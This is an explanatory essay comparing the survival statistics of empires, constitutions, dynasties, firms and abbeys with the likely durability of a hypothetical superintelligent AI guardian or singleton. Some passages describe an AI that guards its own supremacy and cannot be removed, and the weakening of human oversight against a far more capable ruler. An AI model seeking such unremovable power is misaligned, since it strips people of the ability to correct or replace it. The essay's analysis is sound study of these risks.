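# How long human institutions last, and what their record says about an AI guardian

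## What does it mean to compare an AI guardian with old institutions?

A guardian AI is a superintelligent system that holds lasting power and a mandate to protect humanity from catastrophe. Superintelligent here means far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one. Writers propose it because a single catastrophe, such as a war fought with engineered pathogens, might end civilisation, and the human institutions that now guard against such catastrophes can lapse, split or lose interest.

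If an AI guardian broke down after two centuries, humanity would face the old dangers again and might have forgotten how to deal with them. It therefore matters how long a guardian would stay in place and keep doing its job. One way to approach this question is to look at how long empires, dynasties, constitutions, churches, firms and protective bodies have lasted, and what ended them. People disagree about whether that record has much bearing on a machine.

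*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) sketched an early design. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat smarter than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, and it would have orders to block technologies that threatened its work. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. The broader hope is that a superintelligence could neutralise the threats humanity faces from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found five speakers arguing some version of this.

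A guardian strong enough to stop anyone on Earth from building a doomsday weapon would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton without an AI, while a guardian AI that several armed states could switch off would not be a singleton. A singleton also need not seem like a government to the people living under it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent one that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice.

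Calling an AI guardian a singleton can't settle how long it would last. A singleton can by definition fend off every threat to itself, so an arrangement that falls to a rival after 80 years either never was a singleton or had stopped being one before it fell. Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off internal challenges.

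### The outside view and the inside view

No superintelligence has ever governed anything, so there are no past AI guardians from which to estimate how long one would last. There are two other ways to make the estimate. The outside view uses statistics from a reference class, which is a set of past cases chosen for comparison with the new one. The inside view considers how the guardian itself works, what could break it, and whether its design rules out those failures.

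*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why the outside view is well regarded. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but had still made the same sort of guess as everyone else. The team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

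Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace such errors to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The designers of a guardian AI could easily do the same, because it really would be unique in many respects, and they would know far more about those respects than about the fall of dynasties.

Inside-view arguments for a durable guardian usually take a known cause of failure and explain why a machine would escape it. Goertzel answers the worry that power corrupts by calling it a fact about human psychology that need not hold for intelligent systems in general. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the most developed case of this kind and concludes that institutions run by AI could last for millions of years. Such an argument can be right about every cause it names and still fail because of a cause nobody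 thought of. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its arguments do not identify and exclude every possible source of gradual drift in an AI's values. There are also no past AI guardians to test the reasoning against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when advanced AI will arrive, notes that inside-view models may have correlated errors and values historical frequencies as a check on them.

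Flyvbjerg admits two weaknesses in the outside view. It can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and a good reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. The class has to be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case. Old institutions are a broad enough class, but the dispute is over whether they are comparable with an AI guardian.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, thinks that no class of past cases is similar enough to self-improving AI to predict it. The outside view, which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones, became famous through experiments on tasks like homework. Students who expected to finish ten days early finished one day early, as they had the time before. Yudkowsky compares predicting the next essay from earlier ones to drawing another ball from the same barrel, and argues that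 a new kind of mind comes from a different barrel. He also complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. One writer had grouped the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, and so dismissed it. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and so projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would sooner have grouped it with the origin of life.

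Comparing a guardian AI with empires will probably give a shorter estimate of its lifespan than comparing it with the Catholic Church. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson places outside and inside views on a continuum, from views that rely on surface features whose value is widely known to views that rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Choosing churches over empires as the comparison already takes some theory about what makes institutions last.

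Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), wants people to stop using the phrase "outside view" because it now covers everything from careful statistics to a dislike of weird ideas. Kokotajlo distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which rely on fewer cases and looser similarities. Much of the historical evidence offered about AI rulers is analogy. For example, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues against an AI singleton because virtually every system of rigid top-down control has bred pressure to challenge or redistribute that control. That may well be true, but the argument includes no count of cases or measure of how long the pressure took to work. By Kokotajlo's standard, even good data on thousands of states would fall between a reference class and an analogy, because the cases would be numerous but only loosely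 similar to an AI guardian.

The differences between an AI guardian and old institutions do not necessarily favour the guardian. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that human checks on power work because the overseers are roughly as clever as the people they oversee. Legislators with staff economists can judge whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. These checks would all weaken together if the authority were radically more capable, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge. Bostrom notes that when a state stagnates, rivals may overtake it, invade it or give its people a model for reform. A bad singleton, meaning a world order with one highest authority, would have no such rivals. Because outsiders kept correcting the institutions in the historical record, and a guardian might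 lack that help, the record could make its prospects look better than they are.

The two methods err in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. We can start from the rate at which past institutions failed, then estimate how much a given design feature would lower it. For example, the argument that an AI doesn't grow old would justify subtracting the share of past failures that came from ageing leaders. This requires a way to measure survival in numbers.

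### The vocabulary of survival

Medical statisticians worked out most of the terms for patients, but they also apply to institutions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an institution still exists at age t. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted until then. The tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that the survival function describes the event, here an institution's end, not happening, while the hazard rate describes it happening.

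If 1,000 imaginary institutions were founded in the same year, each with a hazard of 0.5% a year at every age, about five would end in the first year. The survival function is S(t) = e^(−0.005t), so 61% would still exist after 100 years, 37% after 200, 8% after 500 and fewer than 1% after 1,000. The half-life, the time by which half of the group has ended, is ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139 years. The mean lifespan is longer, at 1 / 0.005 = 200 years, because a few very old institutions raise the average. A guardian with this hazard would have a 37% chance of completing the 200-year term that Goertzel had in mind.

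A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that an institution's age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. An institution that has stood for 500 years and one founded today have the same even chance of surviving the next 139 years. Real institutions may behave differently. For example, they may show the Lindy effect, the tendency of some kinds of thing to last longer into the future the longer they have already lasted.

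For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a constant hazard would have to be about 0.007% a year, which is about 72 times lower than in the example. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to be about 7,200 times lower than in the example.

Estimating a hazard from history is difficult because many institutions still exist. Suppose a historian examines the 1,000 in year 200, when about 632 have ended and 368 survive. The lifespans of those 368 are censored, meaning the historian knows only that they exceed 200 years. Averaging only the lifespans of the institutions that ended gives about 84 years, far below the true mean of 200. Treating the survivors as if they ended in year 200 gives about 126, which is still too low. The historian can get the right estimate by adding up the years that all 1,000 institutions have lasted and dividing by the number of endings, which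 gives roughly 126,400 / 632 = 200. This method assumes a constant hazard. *TAUS* (2026), a paper on survival methods, describes the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which drops that assumption and builds S(t) step by step from the data while accounting for the censored cases.

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted because the others are no longer visible, has the opposite effect. All 1,000 imaginary institutions had the same hazard, so the roughly seven that remain by year 1,000 were lucky. A visitor who met only those seven might notice that most had written charters and wrongly conclude that charters make institutions last. The historical record is prone to this bias because old institutions keep archives, while short-lived ones often leave nothing behind.

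### Four meanings of "lasting"

All of these calculations depend on what counts as an ending. "Lasting" can mean at least four things, and an institution can last in one sense but not in another, as the Roman dictatorship did. It was an emergency office, and so a kind of guardian. According to Rost, the holder had full authority for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitutional order.

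1. The organisation exists. Rome still had a dictator in 44 BC, more than four centuries after the early ones, though the post had stood empty for over a hundred years in between.
2. Its rules are unchanged. By this test the office had ended by then, because Julius Caesar held it for life.
3. It still pursues its purpose. A dictator who set out to replace the constitutional order had abandoned the purpose, even if he stepped down on time.
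4. It succeeds in that purpose. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned, whereas an equally loyal dictator who lost the war would have failed.

A guardian AI needs the last two. Survival alone is not enough, because the system may have turned to other ends. It also doesn't have to last forever. Goertzel's nanny is supposed to give up power when its term ends, so a planned handover would count as a success. Fixed rules are no guarantee either, because a guardian bound forever to a list of today's dangerous weapons would miss new ones. Success is also a harder test for a guardian than for most institutions. The financial supervisors who failed to prevent the crash of 2008 got new rules and another try, but a guardian that let through one extinction-level catastrophe would have no second chance.

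Most data on institutions cover only the first sense. Founding dates and dates of abolition or conquest are fairly easy to find, but hardly anyone writes down the year in which a body stopped trying to do what it was for. What matters for a guardian is how long the purpose is pursued, and that is usually no longer than the recorded lifespan, unless a successor takes over the work. The inside-view case concerns the last two senses, because Forethought claims that AI institutions could "competently and faithfully" pursue the values their founders chose. Comparing its figure with an empire's lifespan therefore understates how far it departs from precedent, since an empire's dates show only how long it existed.

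## How long do states, dynasties and constitutions last?

Half of the large states and empires in the main historical datasets ended within about 130 to 210 years, and half of written constitutions end within two decades. Researchers broadly agree on these figures, but they disagree about whether a state becomes more likely to end as it gets older. If age itself raises the risk, the cause is probably internal, and a guardian AI without rivals could be as vulnerable to it as an empire surrounded by rivals.

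### Measuring the life of an empire

Much of this research goes back to the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires on historical maps. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) covers 3000 to 600 BC and defines an empire as any relatively large sovereign entity whose parts were not themselves sovereign. A sequel, *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997), uses a simpler working definition of polities as the coloured patches in historical atlases. The patches are mostly the same from one atlas to another, even though historians struggle to define a state in words that fit both ancient Egypt and modern Canada.

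Empires seldom begin or end on a particular day, so Taagepera dated them by their size. He estimated the largest size that each empire held stably, ignoring conquests that lasted only a few years. He then measured the time from when the empire first reached 80% of that size to when it later fell to 50%. By this measure, Egypt's New Kingdom lasted 500 years, from around 1500 BC to around 1000 BC, and the Middle Assyrian empire lasted 50 years.

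Taagepera also set a rule for interruptions, treating a revived empire as a new one if the gap had lasted more than 30% of the first empire's duration. A ten-year Assyrian conquest was too short to end Egypt's Late Period. Foreign rulers were harder to classify. The Hyksos, who came from Syria, ruled Egypt between the Middle and New Kingdoms. Taagepera counted their rule as a break because some of their power base apparently stayed outside the country. If he had decided that they soon became Egyptian, the two kingdoms might have counted as a single empire of record length.

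By 1997 Taagepera had durations for 78 large polities that had ended. The median was 130 years, which had not changed over five millennia, and sixteen polities had lasted 300 years or more. If the risk of ending were the same at every age, a median of 130 years would mean that about 20% of the group, or roughly sixteen of the 78, reached 300 years. These two figures are therefore consistent with age making no difference. The median is a little too low because it leaves out surviving polities such as Russia, which had already lasted 330 years on the same measure.

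Taagepera also found that polities that expanded more slowly tended to last longer. On the average trend, a polity that took 25 years to grow from 20% to 80% of its full size would last about 125 years, and one that took a century would last about 250. A guardian AI might rise faster than either, but the correlation is too weak to forecast how long it would last.

### The case that empires do not age

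Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) applied survival statistics to 41 of Taagepera's empires, from 3000 BC to AD 600. Their lifespans came close to an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. A constant risk of ending produces this distribution, and here the risk was 0.45% each year. As Kemp (2024) puts it in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

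Forty-one cases is a small sample, but *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years, using a database that economists had assembled to study trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years, the median 210 and the standard deviation 310. These figures are close to what an exponential distribution with the same mean would give, which is a median of 207 years (about 69% of the mean) and a standard deviation of 298 (equal to the mean).

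Ciliberti then compared the whole survival curve with an exponential one using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if the hazard were constant, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 71% of samples. As Ciliberti notes, this shows only that the data give no good reason to reject a constant hazard, not that the hazard is constant. The result also slightly favours the exponential curve, because the test assumes a curve chosen in advance, and this curve's mean was taken from the same data.

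Centuries of experience did not improve an empire's chances of survival. Ciliberti attributes this to competition with neighbours who were also adapting, so each empire had to keep improving just to hold its place. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. If it explains the constant hazard, the result may not apply to a singleton, which has no such neighbours.

Ciliberti also checked whether empires shrank before they ended, measuring size roughly by the number of modern countries an empire's territory covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, levelled off and ended without shrinking. Longer-lived ones did shrink, mostly in the last fifth of their existence, but on average they were still large at the end. Anyone judging an empire's health by its territory would often have had no warning of its end.

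### The case that states do age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result. They analysed 324 premodern states from Kemp's MOROS ("mortality of states") database and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians curate. In both datasets, new states had "some benefit of youth" (quoted in Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024), but their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after formation and then levelled off.

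A state's risk of ending stops rising at 200 years, but states don't expire at that age, so headlines about a 200-year "shelf life" are misleading. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, so hardly anyone lives past 100. Because the risk for states leveled off, a few lasted far longer than the rest.

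The researchers suggest that a state might weaken over time from environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Co-author Tim Kohler argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a state depends on its internal condition. On this view, an old state faces the same shocks as a young one but copes less well.

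There is some evidence that societies grow more fragile over time. A system close to a major shift often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which complexity scientists call critical slowing down. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by Kemp, describes two cases. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize farming fell and violence rose. Europe's first farmers went through similar cycles. Shortly before a collapse, populations in both places recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts.

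These were farming populations, though, not the states in the two databases. Marten Scheffer acknowledged in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the necessary data do not exist for most premodern states. The statistics show the risk rising with age, but he said they do not explain why states end. He added that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a durable design in the record.

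### Why the studies can disagree

Sample size may be part of the explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, climbs steadily to 0.5% by year 200 and then stays there. The mean lifespan is then about 270 years. The table compares this with a constant hazard that gives the same mean lifespan.

| Age | Still existing, rising hazard | Still existing, constant hazard |
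|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 82% | 69% |
| 200 years | 55% | 48% |
| 500 years | 12% | 16% |

The two curves never differ by more than about 13 percentage points. With 41 empires, as in Arbesman's sample, a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a constant hazard at the usual 5% threshold only if the gap reaches about 21 points, so it could easily miss ageing of this kind. With Ciliberti's 168 empires, a gap of about 10 points is enough, so the test would probably have detected it.

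Another possible reason is the point from which an empire's duration is counted. Taagepera's measure begins once an empire has reached 80% of its stable maximum size. If Arbesman used those durations unchanged, the analysis left out the early years, when Scheffer and colleagues found the lowest risk. In the illustration, an empire that took a century to grow would already face a hazard of 0.3% a year when counting began, and much of the rise in hazard would be over. The starting point can't explain Ciliberti's result either, because that database dates empires from their beginnings.

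The choice of cases probably matters more. Two of the longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list are Elam, in what is now Iran, at around 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice, at just over 1,000. Kemp left both Elam and the Venetian Empire out of MOROS, along with 28 other polities, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Leaving out very long-lived states makes the risk at advanced ages look higher. MOROS also includes only states whose authority could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. That is a sensible test of statehood, but it excludes regimes that fell apart when their founder died, which makes the risk at young ages look lower. Both choices would make a constant risk appear to rise with age, though it is hard to say by how much.

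Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in Seshat, which reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS and so isn't independent of it. The pattern also remained when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes.

Other analyses disagree about how risk changes with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also uses data from Kemp but finds what demographers call Type II survivorship, meaning a constant risk at every age. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties that found a power law, in which the risk falls with age. Yet Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, which is hard to reconcile with a power law, and 22 cases are too few to settle the question.

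Arbesman, Ciliberti and Scheffer's team at least agree that once a state has passed 200 years, its risk of ending stays roughly level. Among the results above, only the Chinese power law would justify trusting a guardian more because it was old.

### What counts as the death of a state

The end dates in these databases mark very different events. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from a population in a given territory and impose rules on it. MOROS lists over 440 of them, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. A state can end when its political, economic and social institutions fully collapse. It can also end through a fundamental change of political form, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, or merely through a change of ruling family, as when a warlord or a coup replaced a Chinese dynasty.

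These endings affected the people living through them very differently. When Mycenaean Greece collapsed, writing and monumental building disappeared and the population fell, whereas most farmers may have noticed little after a palace coup. MOROS marks the dynastic coups but does not yet record what else each ending involved or what caused it. Kemp calls the database provisional and says that separating real collapses from changes of elite would make it much more useful.

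Even a well-documented state can have several plausible end dates. The Byzantine Empire lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the 7th century, lost Constantinople to crusaders in 1204 and lost it for good to the Ottomans in 1453. The first and last of these events are some 800 years apart. Scheffer and colleagues used both early and late estimates for each state, which accounts for uncertain dates but doesn't settle what counts as an ending. Ciliberti's list counts Rome and Byzantium as one long-lived entity but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Combining Chinese dynasties in the same way would produce fewer, longer lifespans.

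The broad definition partly suits a guardian AI, because a count of total collapses would miss a small group quietly taking over the guardian and using it for their own ends. But the definition also counts reforms that left a state's basic functions intact, and similar changes to a guardian would not be failures. The overall hazard from MOROS therefore mixes real failures with harmless changes.

The analysis also stops at 1800. Scheffer's team left out later states partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently. Scheffer thinks technology and international trade may have made them more stable, but does not rule out that the old pattern still holds. At least one modern state was wrongly expected to last. In 1967, as Taagepera recalls, the anthropologist Raoul Naroll wrote that there seemed to be no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up,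 but it broke up 24 years later.

### The reigns of Chinese emperors

A state can outlast many rulers, so the length of a reign is a separate question. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. This corresponds to a hazard of about 6.9% a year and a mean reign of a little over 14 years.

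That is surprising, because human mortality rises with age. If old age had ended most reigns, emperors who took the throne late would have ruled for less time than those who took it young, and an emperor's yearly risk of losing power would have risen the longer he reigned. Haywood and colleagues found neither pattern. The length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age at accession, and political and social tensions did not build up in a way that made long reigns more precarious.

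An AI guardian would not age, but that advantage might have helped an emperor less than one would think, since whatever ended most reigns struck young and old rulers alike. The result doesn't identify those causes, which must include some deaths from old age.

Haywood and colleagues are more hopeful about institutions, concluding that a stable and civilised society does not need a stable ruler. A dynasty that lasted 300 years, Xu's limit, would have had about twenty reigns of average length. An AI guardian might never face a succession, but society would then lose the chance to replace a bad ruler with a better one when a reign ends.

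### Written constitutions

Constitutions resemble a guardian AI in some ways more than empires do. People design them, write down what they are for, and try to bind later generations to them. The standard study is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. It covers 792 constitutional systems from 1789 to 2006. By the end of 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

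*The Endurance of National Constitutions* estimates that the median constitution lasts 19 years, although the publisher's description of the book says that only half last more than nine. Any such estimate has to treat the 192 surviving constitutions as censored cases, because their final lifespans are unknown.

The next table puts the main findings on a common scale by treating every hazard as constant, which is a simplification for constitutions. The 200-year column matches the term Goertzel proposed for an AI Nanny.

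| Group | Half-life | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 207 years | 0.34% | 85% | 51% |
| Empires (Arbesman) | 152 years | 0.45% | 80% | 40% |
| Large polities (Taagepera) | 130 years | 0.53% | 77% | 34% |
| Constitutions (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) | 19 years | 3.6% | 16% | 0.07% |
| Chinese reigns (Haywood and colleagues) | 10 years | 6.9% | 3% | practically none |

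The choice of reference class greatly affects the estimates in the last column. A guardian as durable as an empire would have a fair chance of serving out a 200-year term, while one as durable as a constitution would have almost none.

The United States constitution shows the limits of that simplification. At a constant hazard with a median lifespan of 19 years, a constitution would have about one chance in 2,700 of lasting the 217 years from 1789 to 2006, so luck is a poor explanation for its survival. Some constitutions must face a much lower hazard than others, either because of how they were written or because of the countries they belong to.

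Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton think that how a constitution is written affects how long it lasts. They treat it as a bargain that holds as long as the powerful groups living under it prefer it to starting again. It is in danger during a crisis, such as a war or an economic collapse, when the executive is tempted to exceed its powers. The constitution survives if politicians can adapt it, or if enough people are willing to defend its limits. Otherwise the executive sets it aside or replaces it.

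Their results fit this account. Constitutions that are easier to amend last longer, and so do those with broad legitimacy, which gives more people a reason to defend them. Neither finding comes from an experiment. A peaceful and united country may find it easier to agree on a widely accepted constitution and to keep it, so the text itself may contribute less to a constitution's survival than it appears to.

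The finding on amendment also depends on what counts as an ending. In the data, a constitution ends when it is replaced but not when it is amended, even if the two changes are equally large. Flexible constitutions may last longer partly because they can change a great deal without being recorded as new.

Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, but the constitutional record suggests that rigid arrangements tend to be replaced when circumstances change. A guardian too powerful to replace could keep enforcing its rules long after they had stopped suiting the people under them. Making the rules easy to amend would deal with this problem, but whoever controlled the amendments could then change the guardian's purpose. The crises a guardian exists to handle would give an executive strong reason to try.

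## How long do churches, monasteries, universities and firms last?

Lifespans vary far more among private and religious institutions than among states. Half of the companies on North American stock markets disappear within about a decade, while Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and Switzerland lasted nearly 500 years on average. Much of that gap is real, but some of it comes from what researchers count as an ending.

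### Listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined 26,561 companies that reported sales to North American investors between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. A company's risk of death was roughly the same at every age, and the half-life was about ten years in every sector with enough companies to study.

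Theorists had expected a firm's risk of dying to depend on its age, because new firms lack experience and business relationships, while old ones accumulate rules or specialise in markets that later vanish. The only clear effect of age that Daepp and colleagues found was a low death rate in the first few years, perhaps because companies raise a lot of cash when they first sell shares. But they measured age from listing rather than founding, so their data miss the years in which most start-ups fail.

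The study also shows how much censoring matters. Using only companies that both appeared and died within the period gave a half-life of seven years. Including those still alive raised it to between 10.5 and 12 years, depending on the method.

Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the "deaths" here, and another 15% are companies that simply left the stock exchange, so a death is often not a failure. Bankruptcy accounts for 4.5%, liquidation for 3.5%, and "other" for 28%. When Daepp and colleagues separated mergers from the remaining deaths, each group still had a roughly constant hazard, at slightly different rates.

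We can use these shares to estimate how long companies would last if we counted only some endings. A 12-year half-life means that companies die at an overall rate of 5.8% a year. If we left out mergers, the rate would fall to about 3.2%, for a half-life of 22 years. If we counted only bankruptcies and liquidations, it would be about 0.46%, for a half-life of 150 years, almost exactly the same as for Arbesman's empires. If we also counted every death marked "other" as a failure, the half-life would be 33 years.

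This calculation treats the causes as competing risks, meaning that they all act at once and removing one leaves the company exposed to the rest. It also assumes that the causes are independent, which they probably aren't, because a struggling company often finds a buyer before it goes bankrupt. Still, the typical lifespan of firms can be 12 years if a takeover counts as a death and 150 years if it doesn't, compared with 150 years for empires. The same question of what counts as a death would arise if a more advanced system absorbed a guardian AI and carried on its work.

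### Very old firms

Daepp and colleagues point out that at a hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe are centuries old. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate, and at 5.8% around 900 would reach 200. But neither rate can account for Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traced its founding to AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Even at the lower rate, the chance of lasting 1,428 years is far below one in a trillion trillion. Some firms must face a much lower hazard than the typical listed company, and family temple builders are not very comparable to listed companies.

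The firm kept mainly its trade, its name and its line of succession over those 14 centuries. According to the firm's tradition, its founder came from Korea to build the Shitennō-ji temple in Osaka, and the firm was still working on the temple in modern times. The Kongō family kept control for about 40 generations, sometimes by adopting a son-in-law as heir. Japanese business families have long used adoption this way to choose a capable adult when no suitable son is available. At Hōshi, an inn whose owners date it to 718, each new head takes the name Zengorō, though the people and the buildings have changed many times.

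Even the end of Kongō Gumi is open to dispute. The family firm ended in 2006 and the Takamatsu construction group bought its assets, but a subsidiary with the old name still builds temples. Someone who cares about the temples might say that the institution survived, while a member of the Kongō family might disagree.

### Benedictine abbeys

Lists of old firms leave out the ones that failed. The best study of monasteries, *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008), avoids this problem by starting from every Benedictine abbey for men known to have existed in one region. It uses historical chronicles to trace 133 of them: 80 in Bavaria, 35 in Baden-Württemberg and 18 in German-speaking Switzerland.

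The 133 abbeys had an average lifespan of 604 years. Rost and colleagues then applied a stricter measure. They ignored everything before the year 1000, because a distinct Benedictine monasticism had not yet formed, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations. This left 119 abbeys with 150 foundations between them, and an average of 463 years.

Two later papers by the same group (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) give slightly different figures. *Back to the Future* reports 134 abbeys and an average of 460 years, while *Monastic Governance* gives "almost 500 years". The differences look like rounding and a small change in the count of abbeys. *Back to the Future* has the same table of closures as the 2008 paper, and the lifespans in it average 463 years.

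| What happened | Foundations | Share | Average lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forces closed it | 79 | 53% | 568 years |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 13% | 387 years |
| It became a collegiate church | 11 | 7% | 313 years |
| Control failure, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 years |
| The monks closed it voluntarily | 6 | 4% | 540 years |
| Still open | 25 | 17% | 287 years |

The outside forces include the Reformation, the state's seizure of church property, peasant revolts and plague. Mismanagement covers poor discipline, insolvency and a shortage of recruits, usually in combination. Monks who converted their abbey into a collegiate church, a community of clergy who may own private property, could keep wealth for themselves. Rost and colleagues class mismanagement, conversion and control failure as agency problems, the conflicts that arise when people who act for an institution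 have interests of their own. These three causes together ended 40 foundations, or about a quarter.

The average of 463 years underestimates a full lifespan, because the final ages of the 25 surviving foundations are still unknown. If we allow for them and assume that an abbey has the same risk of closing every year, the mean is about 555 years and the half-life about 385. But that assumption fits these abbeys badly, because closure depended far more on the date than on the abbey's age. In the abbey-by-abbey list, 48 of the 125 closures fall in 1802 and 1803, when German rulers took over church lands. Amorbach was about 1,100 years old and Ochsenhausen was 411 when both closed in 1803.

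For the same reason, the 79 outside closures are not independent evidence, because most of them came from two upheavals. Without those upheavals, the average lifespan would have been much higher. The timing of those upheavals also explains much of the difference in lifespan between causes of closure. The closures of 1803 could only affect abbeys that had survived until then, so they inevitably ended many that were already old.

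Rost and colleagues say that at most a quarter of the abbeys ended because of agency problems. That limit seems too low. They acknowledge that excessive wealth and a poor reputation may have turned opinion against the abbeys. If that wealth also helped to attract the rulers who seized them, some of the endings listed as external had partly internal causes.

An institution that converts to another form can survive as an organisation without keeping its original practices. The abbey of Wiesensteig became a collegiate church around 1100 and lasted another 700 years, but its members gave up the shared property that had been central to monastic life.

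### How the abbeys governed themselves

Rost and colleagues attribute the abbeys' stability to shared values, internal democracy and outside inspection. A candidate first lives in the monastery for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows. The monks must approve him before he can join for life. All full members vote to elect the abbot, decide important business and choose representatives for an advisory council. Every four or five years, delegates from an association of abbeys visit to examine the accounts, the monks' discipline and any abuse of authority.

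The members also share a text, the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict. *Back to the Future* attributes much of the Rule's long use to flexible wording, which let each generation adapt it to new conditions while keeping its basic principles. This resembles the finding that constitutions last longer when easier to amend, although the monks reinterpreted the Rule without changing its words.

The Swiss abbey of Engelberg, which dates from 1120, had many bad abbots. Johann Strin, abbot from 1442 to 1450, squandered its fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in the monastery. Ulrich Stalder was lazy, and the people of the valley revolted in 1488 while he was abbot. To see how well the abbey coped with bad leaders, Inauen and colleagues used descriptions in historical biographies to classify its abbots as good or bad. Good abbots served for 19 years on average and bad ones for under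 eight, even though abbots held office for life. Outsiders had interfered in the election of 64% of the bad abbots but only 11% of the good ones.

Hindsight may have biased the sorting, because a chronicler might think worse of an abbot who had been forced out. But if the sorting is roughly right, Engelberg lasted for nine centuries partly because it removed poor leaders, rather than because it reliably chose good ones. A guardian AI that nobody can remove would lack that safeguard.

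Inspectors can also miss what matters most. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2015) draws on a survey of 106 Catholic religious communities, taken a few months before sexual abuse scandals broke in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2010. Inspectors paid close attention to daily conduct and shared norms in the communities that escaped scandal, but concentrated more on business in the affected ones. This is a correlation, and undiscovered abuse would distort it. The study still shows that religious communities could stay open and pass regular inspections while failing people in their care.

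### The Catholic Church

The abbeys belong to the much older Catholic Church, which is nearly 2,000 years old by its own account, though historians generally think Rome had no single ruling bishop until the second century. People cite the Church more than any other example in arguments about durable institutions, but one institution that still exists can show only that such longevity is possible. We can't tell from it how likely that longevity was. The Manichaean church, which arose in the third century, also had its own scriptures and hierarchy and spread from the Roman Empire to China, but it died out.

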